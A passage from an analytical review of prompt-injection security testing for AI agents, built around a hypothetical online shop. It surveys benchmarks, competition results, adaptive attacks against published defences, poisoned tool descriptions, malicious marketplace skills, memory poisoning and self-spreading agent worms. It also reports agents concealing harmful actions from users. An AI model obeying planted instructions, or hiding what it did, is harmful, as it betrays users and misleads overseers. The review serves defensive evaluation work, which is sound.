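These exclusions are easy to defend. *Agent-Sentry* works by stopping tool calls, so it cannot stop an injection that changes only what the agent tells the user. Russinovich argues that when a user asks an agent to follow the instructions in a document, obeying them is arguably correct, and that a separate system should check whose instructions count. Ruan and colleagues start their memory tests with already poisoned memory, so they can measure whether the agent acts on it and don't need to simulate the earlier conversation.

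But each exclusion also leaves out something the shop needs to know. A seller who gets the agent to call a rival's kettle unsafe falls outside *Agent-Sentry*'s scope. From Ruan and colleagues' results, the shop could learn whether its agent acts on a false refund rule in its memory, but not how easily a customer could put one there.

Six of the seven papers leave out the malicious user, partly because most of them study indirect injection, which by definition has an honest user. Research on dishonest customers tends to assume instead that the tools and database are trustworthy, as TACT-Bench did. None of the seven lets the attacker edit the system prompt or names an insider or another agent as an attacker. None of them would cover the shop's help-desk employee who adds a line to a refund article, unless the tester treated the knowledge base as outside content.

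The least tested case is an attacker who is both the user and the source of content the agent reads. Suppose a seller opens a customer account and asks the agent to handle a return as his own product page describes. Tests of indirect injection exclude this case because they cover only honest users. Russinovich's would exclude it even if the user were honest, because the user told the agent to follow the page. Tests of dishonest users exclude it because they treat the page as safe. Ruan and colleagues include malicious users and malicious content, but never together. The exceptions are DoomArena's combined test and DTap, whose direct attackers could also plant content.

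A paper can also narrow its scope through its choice of tasks. *Agent-Sentry* criticises the tasks in two existing benchmarks for leaving sensitive details entirely to untrusted content, as when a user asks the agent to pay whatever account a document names. The paper introduces a larger benchmark that includes requests stating those details directly. Its defence blocked over 96% of attacks there, compared with 94.3% of successful injections on the two older benchmarks. The difference is small, but a reader who compared only the threat models would not know that the tasks had changed.

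### What the surveys counted

Seven papers are too few to show what a whole field neglects, but two surveys from 2026 counted more systematically. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* sorted 116 papers into a grid. The rows are seven layers of an agent system: the model, its reasoning, memory, tools, coordination between agents, the ecosystem of software packages and tool servers, and governance. The columns group attacks by how long they take to have their effect. Some work within a single model call or a single session, some span several sessions, and others develop as slow drift or a hidden trigger that may lie dormant indefinitely.

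The 116 papers filled 144 places in the grid because a paper can appear in more than one cell. Only 9 of those places (6.3%) were in the six cells where the three highest layers meet the two slowest kinds of attack. An even spread across the grid's 28 cells would have put about 31 there. Seven cells contained no defence, though researchers had already documented attacks in three of them.

The survey also argues that the neglected region contains the most severe threats. This claim is less convincing because the survey never measures severity, and one of its examples, the corruption of long-term memory, belongs to the memory layer, which is outside the region. One person assigned all the papers to cells, and no second coder checked the assignments. The survey estimates that the region's share would stay below 9% even if doubtful assignments were changed, so the scarcity itself is probably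 real.

It also found that none of ten benchmarks tested attacks that span sessions or lie dormant. At the shop, for example, a customer might get a false rule into the agent's notes today and benefit from it next week. The finding holds for those ten benchmarks, one of which contains no attacks, but it no longer describes the field. AgentLAB, a 2026 benchmark with 644 attack cases, includes attacks that plant false memories in one phase and exploit them in a later scenario.

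Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) examined 22 studies that carried out attacks on agents and published at least some of their code, prompts or data. Their survey, *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, includes AgentLAB. Sixteen of the studies tested only a single agent, and six tested several agents working together. Only seven of the 22 tested a defence. The survey also covered eleven benchmarks, ten of them limited to single agents. Prompt injection, jailbreaks, poisoned memory and attacks through tools got most of the attention, while human oversight, governance and attacks across sessions got less.

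Baek and colleagues warn that these gaps are in the work they selected, and that others may have studied the neglected threats. Their count excluded studies with no public materials. The two surveys also share four benchmarks, so they are not independent evidence. Both still found little work on attacks that involve several agents or last beyond one session.

Baek and colleagues also describe two studies of groups of agents in which the safest design seems to depend on the kind of attacker. Groups that passed work along a chain were particularly vulnerable when an attacker intercepted messages between agents. But chains were generally among the designs that leaked least when one agent tried to extract private data from another in its group. Baek and colleagues do not treat this as a contradiction, because the attackers, communication rules and measured harms all differed. Either study alone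 would mislead a company choosing between designs.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* also offers a general argument for testing each point of attack. It proves that a defence that reads only one layer does not improve the chance of detecting an attack confined to another. This follows almost directly from its definitions, since such an attack leaves no trace in the layer the defence reads. The result has little bearing on protections inside the model, which reads everything in one context window, but it is a useful reminder for filters. If the shop's filter reads only product descriptions, no number of successful tests against sellers will show how the agent copes with a lie in the chat.

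### The case for a narrow scope

Researchers can reply that a narrow scope makes an experiment interpretable. DoomArena's comparison of a malicious user with a malicious catalogue is weak because several things changed at once. *ClawSafety* confines its attacker to one channel at a time and keeps the structure of its tests constant, so it can compare skills, emails and web pages within the same scenario. If the attacker could use all three at once, a success would not show which one had worked.

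Russinovich separated tool hijacking, where planted text makes the agent call a tool of the attacker's choice, from parameter manipulation, where the agent makes a legitimate call with a detail that the attacker chose. In the shop, emailing a customer's address to the seller would be hijacking, and paying a genuine refund into the wrong account would be parameter manipulation. His defence largely neutralised the hijacking but only reduced the manipulation. A combined success rate would have hidden this difference, and the shop might have left its refund tool unprotected.

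This reply justifies the design of each experiment, but passing one experiment doesn't show that an agent is secure. The shop can still change one thing at a time and run more experiments. Its six attacker profiles require six tests with a single attacker and fifteen with a pair. If that is too many, it should at least test the single attackers and then the pairs of roles that one person can easily fill, starting with the seller who opens a customer account. Pairs that need two people to cooperate, such as a courier and a help-desk employee, can probably wait.

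## How strong an attacker should a test assume?

After choosing which attackers to test, the shop has to decide how much effort to assume from each. A tester who plants one sentence in a kettle description and gives up when the agent ignores it is a much weaker attacker than a seller who rewrites the description every evening for a month. Both have the same access, but against the same defence the tester may succeed 1% of the time and the seller over 95%.

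### 272,000 attempts on 13 models

Gray Swan AI followed its 2025 competition with another, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, and published the results in March 2026. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios. Participants wrote text for one marked spot in an email, file or web page, saw how the agent reacted, and could try again as often as they liked. They submitted the attacks they thought had worked for judging, about 67,600 in total, and 8,648 passed.

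That is 12.8% of submissions but 3.2% of attempts. The published rates are per attempt, so comparing them with the 27.1% for indirect attacks in 2025 is misleading, because that figure is per session and each session included many attempts. Per attempt, the rates in the two competitions were almost the same, at 3.4% and 3.2%, although the earlier one included direct attacks and the later one had stricter rules for success.

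The table compares the most and the least resistant model. It leaves out four scenarios from a trial round, except in the last row.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | about 12,000 | about 19,600 |
| Successful attempts | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Scenarios with at least one success | 13 of 37 | 37 of 37 |
| Success when the organisers reran 2,679 attacks that had worked on some model | 2.5% | 45% |

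Opus 4.5 looks 17 times as safe as Gemini 2.5 Pro if we count attempts, but less than three times as safe if we count scenarios. An attacker who needs to succeed only once will care more about scenarios. In the rerun, the collected attacks succeeded more often against Qwen3 VL 235B (53%) and Nova 1 Premier (51%) than against Gemini, although Gemini had been the easiest target for participants who could adapt their texts to each model.

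The published rates normally leave out attacks that the agent's final reply revealed. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about 53% of those, which gives the published 8.5%. Opus 4.5 hid the action in only 23.7% of the attempts where it took it. Its published rate of 0.5% therefore suggests that it took the action in about 2% of attempts, four times the published rate. The shop should use the higher figure for a stolen address, because the seller has the address even if the agent reports sending it.

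### An upper bound on what?

Gray Swan's researchers call these rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn. Participants saw the whole conversation up to the point where their text went in, including which tools the agent had already used. They also knew the exact tool call they had to produce, including its details. A real seller would have to find most of this out. The organisers also asked AI companies to switch off any filters around their models, and they ran most of the models without extended reasoning. Reasoning may help a little, since attacks on the model Kimi K2 in the rerun succeeded 35% of the time without it and 30% of the time with it.

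The bound applies only to attackers who work under the competition's limits. Participants could plant text in one place, and the agent had one turn. An attacker who can plant text in two places, or follow up on the agent's reply, might do better.

The published rates are averages over all participants, from beginners to experts. The participants knew more than a typical attacker, but many were probably less skilled than a determined one. A small number of people had a large influence on the results. One person's template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A seller who got hold of that template would start with a much better chance than 0.5%, so the published rate is not an upper limit on his chance of success.

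Attacks that worked on the strongest model, Opus 4.5, also transferred best, succeeding on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus 4.5. If the shop develops its test attacks on a cheap model and then runs them against an expensive one, most will probably fail, but that would be weak evidence that the expensive model is secure.

### What a small rate means over many tries

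If each try succeeds with probability $p$ and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

$$P_k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

The term in brackets is the chance that one try fails, and raising it to the power $k$ gives the chance that all $k$ tries fail. The table applies the formula to the competition's rates.

| Chance per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
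| 0.5% (Opus 4.5, as published) | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 2.1% (Opus 4.5, including attacks that the reply revealed) | 19% | 88% | almost 100% |
| 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 59% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The formula makes a useful warning, but as a forecast it can be badly wrong, in either direction, because real tries are not independent.

One reason is that some targets are harder than others. Opus 4.5 faced about 324 attempts per scenario on average. If every attempt had had the same 0.5% chance of success, attackers would have been expected to succeed in about 30 of the 37 scenarios, but they succeeded in 13. Participants didn't spread their attempts evenly, which explains some of the gap, but some scenarios were probably nearly impossible to attack successfully while others were fairly easy.

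Variation of this kind always pulls the true figure below the formula's. If scenario $i$ has its own chance $p_i$, and $\bar p$ is the average over $n$ scenarios, then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right] \le 1-(1-\bar p)^k$$

Suppose that an attacker has a 5% chance of success per try in one scenario out of ten and no chance in the other nine. The average is 0.5% per try. After 100 tries, the attacker has succeeded in about 10% of scenarios, compared with 39% if every scenario had a 0.5% chance. Another 900 tries barely increase the 10%.

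Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, shows the same pattern. Superalign, in an article that restates figures from the model's system card, gives the results of Anthropic's attacks on an agent that operates a computer through its screen. Without extra safeguards, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time with one try and 78.6% of the time with 200. The formula would reach 78.6% after about eight tries and would be indistinguishable from 100% after 200. About a fifth of the targets apparently withstood everything. (Safeguards cut the rate at 200 tries to 57.1%, and an agent limited to coding tasks resisted all 200 attempts with or without them.)

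Attack texts also differ in how often they work. When the Arena's organisers reran successful attacks on the same model, they often failed, but at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. That is about a hundred times the average success rate against Opus 4.5, so a text that has worked once is much more likely to work than one picked at random.

Suppose one in a hundred descriptions planted in the shop works half the time and the other 99 never work, which again averages 0.5%. A seller posts one description, and 1,000 customers ask about his kettle. The formula predicts about five stolen addresses and a 99% chance of at least one. He actually has a 99% chance of stealing none and a 1% chance of stealing about 500. The average is the same, but a shop that planned for five thefts would be unprepared for 500.

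That seller has to keep whichever description he posted. A seller who poses as a customer to test his descriptions can replace each one that fails. If he tries a hundred, he has a 63% chance of finding one that works, which he can then leave up for every customer. The ability to revise matters much more to him than the average success rate. The shop can limit how often a seller may edit a description and look more closely at those who edit most.

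Attackers also learn, which can push the true figure above the formula's. In the Arena, successes on each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas. For a few models, successes came faster between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because somebody found a strategy that worked and reused it.

### Attempt counts in system cards

In a system card, an AI company describes how it tested a model before release. According to Digital Applied (2026), the June 2026 card for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive prompt injection against coding agents, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8. The tests used 200 attempts per scenario.

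The summary doesn't specify whether the 0.41% refers to attempts or scenarios. If 0.41% of individual attempts succeeded, an attacker with 200 independent attempts at one scenario would have a 56% chance of getting through at least once. If attackers succeeded in 0.41% of scenarios after 200 attempts at each, the same attacker would get through in about one scenario in 240. These readings imply very different levels of resistance to attack, so a success rate from a system card is hard to use unless the card states how many attempts the attacker had and whether the percentage refers to attempts or scenarios.

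Results also depend on the choice of test. Anthropic describes Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, as broadly comparable to its predecessors in resisting attacks on agents. Its scores for coding and computer use fell between those of Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. But it got the best result yet on an external prompt injection benchmark by Gray Swan.

Comparisons between companies are weaker still, because they use different attackers. OpenAI uses GPT-Red, while Anthropic's Opus 4.6 tests used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan. A model that resists GPT-Red 99% of the time and a model that resists Shade 95% of the time may be equally robust. The earlier comparison of failure rates for GPT-6 Astra (8.5%) and Opus 5 (4.8%) is meaningful only if the same attacker made the same number of attempts against both.

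These figures also go out of date within months. Both companies published new cards in November 2026. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 has a section on prompt injection in agentic systems (Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. A shop that rents one of these newer models should start from that model's card, since the rates for Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra describe earlier models.

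### Fixed attack texts

A static attack is a fixed text written without regard to the defence it will meet, while an adaptive attack is revised by the attacker against that defence. Static attacks need few resources and allow fair comparisons because every agent gets the same text. They remain common. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on static tests of jailbreaks, which are messages meant to make a model produce prohibited content, and another on conversations with several turns.

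The best known static test for agents is AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark with four simulated workplaces. It has more than 900 test cases, each of which pairs an ordinary task, such as summarising unread emails, with an attacker's goal, such as sending calendar entries to an outside server. The planted text sits inside realistic content, for example the body of an email. After the run, a program inspects the simulated mailbox or bank account to see whether the attack succeeded. The benchmark also checks whether an agent can achieve the attacker's goal when a user asks for it directly, which helps to separate agents that resist an attack from agents that can't carry it out.

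AgentDojo's tasks and checks have held up better than its attack texts. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, from June 2026, kept 80 of its task pairs but replaced the standard attack texts with ones that programs wrote and improved. On the small open-weight model Qwen3-4B, a program that could only query the model succeeded 45.2% of the time, compared with 24.1% for one that used the model's weights. On GPT-5, the query-only program succeeded about 5% of the time, and texts tuned on small models did not carry over to it.

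The choice of attacking model also affected the result. More capable models wrote better injections, while models with a lot of safety training sometimes refused to write any. A tester who gets a low success rate from an automated attacker should therefore check whether the attacker refused.

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) showed in *Indirect Prompt Injections* that a simple defence can now stop the fixed attack texts. A second language model reads each tool output and removes anything that looks like an injection before the agent sees it. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, this defence cut the attack success rate from 57.7% to 0%. The share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 83.0% to 74.1% when nobody was attacking, and rose from 50.0% to 69.2% under attack.

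Bhagwatkar and colleagues obtained similar results on three other public benchmarks (Agent Security Bench, InjecAgent and τ-Bench) without tuning the defence to any of them. On Agent Security Bench, 16.3% of the attacks still succeeded. They attribute this to the scoring, because some of the attacker's tools are harmless but the benchmark counts every use of them as a successful attack.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks are too easy, not that the problem is nearly solved, and they blame weak attacks in particular. Theirs is the more plausible reading, because a test that a simple filter can pass perfectly cannot show whether another defence is better. InjecAgent's "enhanced" attacks worked less well than its basic ones, probably because they looked too obviously malicious. Bhagwatkar and colleagues therefore propose a stronger attack that starts with standard texts and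 escalates only when they fail. In the last stage, a language model repeatedly rewrites the text, taking the defence into account.

### Twelve defences, tested again

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, adapting their methods to each one. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The table shows four of the defences that are meant to stop prompt injection in agents.

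| Defence | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting (marks off parts of the text) | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign (trains the model to resist) | 2% | 96% |
| MELON (compares two runs of the agent) | 0.95% | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

MELON's figures in the two columns are not strictly comparable. The 0.95% is the defence's published result with GPT-4o, as Bhagwatkar and colleagues cite it, while Nasr and colleagues attacked it on Llama-3.3-70B. The change of model is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The 96% for Meta SecAlign supports Ye and colleagues' suspicion that models trained this way mostly memorise known attacks.

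The fixed-attack column is itself unreliable. With untrusted text marked off, Nasr and colleagues measured an attack success rate of about 1% on AgentDojo, but Chen and colleagues measured 15.3% with a DeepSeek model and Bhagwatkar and colleagues 41.7% with GPT-4o. The three teams used different models, and perhaps somewhat different versions of the defence. A company that read only one of these papers could think the defence excellent or nearly useless, depending on which it read.

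Defences that screen text with a separate detector did little better. Nasr and colleagues tested four, and adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. They still consider detectors worth having because detectors are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attackers.

The MELON result helps separate the effects of an attacker's knowledge and persistence. An attacker who knew nothing about the defence but could keep revising his text reached 76%, and full knowledge added 19 points. Keeping the defence secret would therefore have protected the shop only a little. This is one defence on one model, but it suggests that a tester who can make only one improvement should let the attacker revise his text rather than give him more knowledge of the defence.

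Human attackers did even better than programs. Nasr and colleagues organised an online contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the fixed attacks never succeeded, the automated search succeeded in 69%, and the human participants succeeded in all of them. A scenario counted as a human success if any participant succeeded, so the result reflects the group's combined efforts and doesn't show that a typical person would beat the program.

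In these retests, Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power, because they wanted to find out whether the defences could be broken, not how much effort it would take. Some attackers also received information that outsiders rarely get. Against the detectors, for example, the search got feedback after every try on how suspicious its text had looked. A rate of 95% therefore means that a determined attacker with these advantages will almost always get in, but it isn't an estimate of how many of the shop's dishonest sellers would.

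Even so, the shop should test against a seller who keeps revising his text. The fixed texts are still worth running after every change to the agent, since they take almost no effort and catch obvious problems, but an agent may pass them just because it saw them in training.

### Tests that exaggerate the danger

Weak attackers make an agent look safer than it is. Errors in the test software can have the opposite effect. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, September 2026) audited a benchmark for indirect injection and its harness, the program that sets up each test, plants the attack and scores the result. The harness had never delivered 39 of the 43 attack texts. It planted a text only if the test's description of where to put it matched one of four fixed phrases, and otherwise skipped it without warning. The tests with undelivered texts still ran and counted as attacks.

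Undelivered attacks did not necessarily make the agent look safe in this harness, because the agent still read whatever default content was in the shared test environment, including a single crude attack text. The benchmark was presented as a varied set of attacks but in effect ran much the same one dozens of times.

The scoring was also wrong. The harness recorded a success whenever the agent used a tool that the attacker wanted it to use, regardless of what the agent did with the tool. In the shop, suppose a customer asks for a refund on her cracked kettle, and a planted review asks for a refund to the reviewer's account. If the agent correctly pays the customer, the test still reports a successful attack. Shaw scored the records of 258 attack runs by both methods. By tool name alone, 56 attacks (21.7%) succeeded. When a success also required the right details, such as the attacker's email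 address, three attacks (1.2%) succeeded.

The combined effect on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, was to reduce the attack success rate from 62.8% in earlier results from the audited harness to 0 of 43 in Shaw's corrected harness. The model read the planted text in 41 of the 43 tests and completed the legitimate part of the task in 72% of them, so it wasn't merely failing to act.

Gemma 4 12B was another model wrongly described as incapable. The old harness had reported that it rejected every honest request because it could not use tools, but Shaw found that it handled all ten of a set of simple tool tasks. It had failed earlier because the test environments lacked files the tasks required. The same error had made an agent with no defence appear to reject honest requests for security reasons, which is impossible. The shop can use this to check its own tests, because if the undefended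 agent seems to block honest customers, something is wrong with the test.

Shaw also warns against mistaking a lack of capability for safety. A third small model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, failed all ten simple tasks. It would score very well against any attack that needs a tool call, but for reasons unrelated to security, so Shaw reports its security as unmeasurable.

Shaw audited only one harness, with five tools, for such errors and calls for the same audit of other benchmarks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues report a similar scoring problem in Agent Security Bench, which suggests that the harness Shaw audited isn't unique, but two cases are too few to show how much of the published evidence is affected. AgentDojo should be less exposed to the scoring error because its checks are based on what happened in the simulated mailbox or account.

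Shaw also cautions that the attacks were static, so the 0% shows only that the earlier finding was wrong, not that the model is safe. The sample was small, too. Even if the 43 attacks were typical, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 8%, close to that of the weakest model in the Arena.

The formula for repeated tries shows how many tests the shop would need. To be 95% confident that the success rate is below $p$, it must see no success in

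$$k \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

tries. For a rate of 0.5%, that is about 600 failed attacks in a row. They would have to be 600 different attempts by an attacker who is really trying, because running one harmless text 600 times would only confirm that the text is harmless.

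## What can attackers do through tools, shared memory and other agents?

The shop could run 600 test attacks posing as a seller and still learn nothing about attacks by the courier, which wrote its parcel-tracking tool. Many threat models treat toolmakers, the agent's memory and the other agents it talks to as trusted by default. They rarely include the companies whose products an agent recommends as attackers, perhaps because those companies want sales rather than stolen data.

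### A tool description works before the tool runs

Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. When the agent's software connects to a program called an MCP server, it receives a name and description for each tool the server offers and puts them into the model's context. The courier can attack through the description of its tracking tool. Unlike a tool's output, the description reaches the agent before any task begins, and it can influence how the agent uses other tools. For example, it might claim that every email to a customer must also go to an address the courier controls. If the agent complied, it would use the shop's own email tool to send the courier those emails, even if the tracking tool never ran.

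In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured how often attacks through poisoned tool descriptions succeed. They took 353 tools from 45 real servers and wrote 1,348 test cases with the help of language models. Each test case added one tool with a poisoned description, and an attack counted as successful if the model tried to use a legitimate tool as the attacker wanted. The average success rate across 20 model settings was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Attacks that changed one detail of a call the user wanted, such as an email's recipient, succeeded most often (46.7%). In the shop example, this would be a genuine refund sent to the wrong account.

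Models almost never refused, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in under 3% of cases. Turning on reasoning raised the attack success rate by 22 to 35 percentage points in each of the four sizes of Qwen3 tested. Wang and colleagues suggest that more capable models follow instructions better, including the attacker's. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the attack texts were fixed, so the results are weak evidence of how a current model would do against a determined tool maker.

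The difference between attacks through tool descriptions and tool outputs is more likely to last. *Same Payload, Different Channel* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026) tested ten open-weight models with identical malicious text in different places. For the five models whose makers promote them for agent work, attacks succeeded 53.3% of the time when the text was in a tool's description and 6.7% when it was in the tool's output. Attacks through the description succeeded more often in nine of the ten models. Similarly, in DTap, poisoned tools and skills succeeded more often than text planted in the environment.

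Wang and colleagues appear to have found the opposite. When they moved attack texts written for tool outputs into tool descriptions, the attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time on Qwen3-8B, compared with 41.8% for their own descriptions. This is probably because the borrowed texts were bare commands. A command in a tool output arrives in the middle of a task, but one in a description needs to specify when it applies and give a plausible reason. A shop that tested the courier's description with attacks written for product pages would therefore wrongly conclude that it was safe.

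### Harmful code inside a working tool

A tool maker also controls the tool's code. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studies that code. The paper notes that harmful code hurts someone only if a user installs the tool and the agent then chooses it for a task, but it leaves those two steps to earlier research. A tool that runs on the user's computer has the same access to files as the agent, including the agent's memory and stored passwords. It receives the conversation only if the agent passes it on.

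Hu and colleagues' system had language models write tools with 13 kinds of harmful behaviour, such as copying out passwords, adding false records to the agent's memory or slowing the agent down. It ran each tool in a closed environment, and if the tool didn't work, the model tried again. This produced 1,300 purely harmful tools, which cost one to three cents each with commercial models. They then hid the harmful functions in 5,727 real tools. They ran 130 of these by hand, and all 130 did both their advertised job and the harm.

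VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus products, missed nearly all the malicious tools. Hu and colleagues combined six scanners and flagged a tool if any one of them raised an alarm. This missed only about 8% of the disguised tools, but it also flagged about 66% of 1,147 harmless code collections. Suppose the shop scanned 10,000 tools, 100 of them malicious. At these rates, it would catch about 92 of the malicious tools and raise about 6,500 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 70 would be real.

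The weak point of this experiment is that it used these tools only in the laboratory, so it didn't test whether a developer would install one or an agent would choose it. The courier's tool may also run on the courier's own computers. The shop then can't scan the code, but the code can't read the shop's files either, and the courier gets only what the agent sends. The tool's description would then be the main danger, because it can lead the agent to send more.

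### Malicious skills in public marketplaces

Attackers publish harmful extensions, and people install them. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) started from 98,380 public skills and confirmed from their behaviour that 157, or about one in 630, were malicious. One actor was responsible for 54.1% of the activity, and the marketplaces removed all 157 after the researchers reported them. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* describes a larger campaign on ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw. Investigators traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. Publishing a skill there required only an instruction file and an account more than a week old.

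These totals are a poor guide to the number of attackers. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills on ClawHub by hand, but it counts a skill again each time somebody republishes it under a new name. The studies also used different scanning methods and dates, so they cannot show whether the problem is growing.

Most of the malicious skills found on ClawHub are ordinary malware packaged as agent skills. *MalSkillBench* (2026) classified 703 of them and found that 607 (86.3%) asked the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite before a harmless-looking task. This is strong evidence that attackers use skills to gain a foothold, but weak evidence that they already write tool descriptions to redirect agents. On that question, *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) cites a scan that found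 tool poisoning in 5.5% of 83 randomly chosen servers, which is only four or five servers.

Skills can also impersonate each other. In a case study on OpenClaw, Deng and colleagues had a malicious skill silently replace a legitimate one, so that an ordinary request produced whatever the attacker chose. They did not measure how often this works. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) notes that a skill can be risky even without an attacker if it gives the agent more authority than the job needs.

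The courier is less likely to attack the shop than an anonymous publisher is, because the shop knows who the courier is and has a contract with it. But an intruder or a dishonest employee at the courier could edit the description after the shop had approved it, and the agent would read the new text the next time its software connected. The shop should therefore review a changed description before the agent sees it, as it would review changed code.

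### One customer's chat, another customer's answer

Some agents keep records of past conversations and look up similar ones when a new request comes in. If all customers share one store, whatever the agent records from one customer's chat may reach another, so an attacker could influence other customers' chats without permission to edit the store.

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents MINJA, an attack on agents that store each request with the reasoning that followed it and later read the most similar records as worked examples. The attacker asks normal-looking questions about one product but attaches a false claim that leads the agent to reason towards a different product. The attacker then repeats such questions with less and less of the claim, until the stored questions look ordinary. When an honest shopper asks about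 the first product, the agent retrieves those records and imitates them.

One of the three agents did shopping tasks in a simulated web shop with 1.18 million real products. For each of nine pairs of products, Dong and colleagues mixed 15 attack requests with 50 ordinary ones and then sent 30 test requests. The agent went to the attacker's product in 77.4% of the tests when it ran on GPT-4 and in 98.9% when it ran on GPT-4o. The average over all the agents and tasks was 76.8%. The shopping agent stored only requests that its user had approved, but this did not stop the attack because the attacker was that user. A seller with a customer account could use this attack to steer shoppers from a rival's product to their own.

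The memory stores in these tests were nearly empty at the start. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on an agent that hospital staff share to look up medical records, trying to make it return the wrong patient's data. They compared an empty memory with one that already held six genuine records, two of them about the targeted patient.

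| Model | Attack success, empty memory | Attack success, six genuine records |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 6.67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.94% | 0% |

The drop is large, but the test used only one pair of patients, one question and two small models. The 6.67% also can't be a share of the 50 attempts in the design, so it probably comes from fewer.

Dong and colleagues had also added genuine records, which made almost no difference in their web shop. The attack succeeded 98.9% of the time with 25 ordinary requests and 97.8% of the time with 100. Those requests concerned other products, however, while Sunil and colleagues included records about the patient under attack. Genuine records probably protect a topic mainly when they are about that topic. A best-selling kettle with hundreds of genuine questions would then be harder to attack than a product that went on sale yesterday. But in one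 of Dong and colleagues' medical datasets, unrelated records cut the success rate from 68.9% to 31.1%, perhaps because the questions there were short and similar.

The strongest doubt about MINJA is whether real agents share memory between users. Dong and colleagues answer that many do, because an agent needs records of many different tasks to learn from. Designers are still moving towards shared memory. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) proposes a memory that pools what an agent has learned from all its users and keeps each user's preferences separate. Dong and colleagues also argue that an attacker could get round separate memories by taking over someone's account. This is less convincing, because an attacker who controls a customer's account can already see her orders without poisoning the agent's memory.

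Other agents store selected facts instead of whole conversations, which should filter out some planted text, but *MemPoison* (2026) reports attack success rates of up to 95% against such memories. Some earlier attacks were less realistic. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises one for requiring the agent to store the same text hundreds of times, which any system that removes duplicates would prevent.

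A poisoned memory can also get past a test that would catch a direct attack. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) separates planting the text from triggering it in a later, unrelated request, and finds that agents with low attack success rates within one interaction remain vulnerable across several. Limiting memory would help, but according to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), the settings that give attackers more opportunities to poison memory, such as storing and retrieving a lot, are the same ones that make an agent better at long tasks.

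### Instructions that travel between agents

Experiments first showed in 2024 that text can make one model copy it to the next, though only in simplified systems. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) cites two of them. In Morris II, self-copying prompts spread among email assistants, and in Prompt Infection, they passed between models that messaged each other directly. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a third 2024 experiment, which simulated up to a million agents chatting in random pairs.

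In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked the released version of OpenClaw on a private network. The attack started with a message in a group chat that the agent read, or with a skill in the marketplace. The message or skill gets the agent to copy instructions into a file that it loads at the start of every session, where they carry the authority of its system prompt. The infected agent then repeats the instructions to other agents during ordinary conversation. In 2,250 trials with five models, 63% of the attacks succeeded, and 82% did when the infection came through a skill. The instructions passed from one agent to the next up to five times in a row. These chains usually broke down because each model slightly reworded the text when passing it on.

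Zhang and colleagues describe the attack as starting from a single message, but their procedure lets the infected agent try again and send persuasive follow-ups if the target hesitates. The 63% rate therefore applies to a persistent attacker. OpenClaw's own sandbox, a setting that isolates the agent from the rest of the computer, stopped the attack completely. However, none of the public configurations they examined had switched on the controls capable of breaking the cycle.

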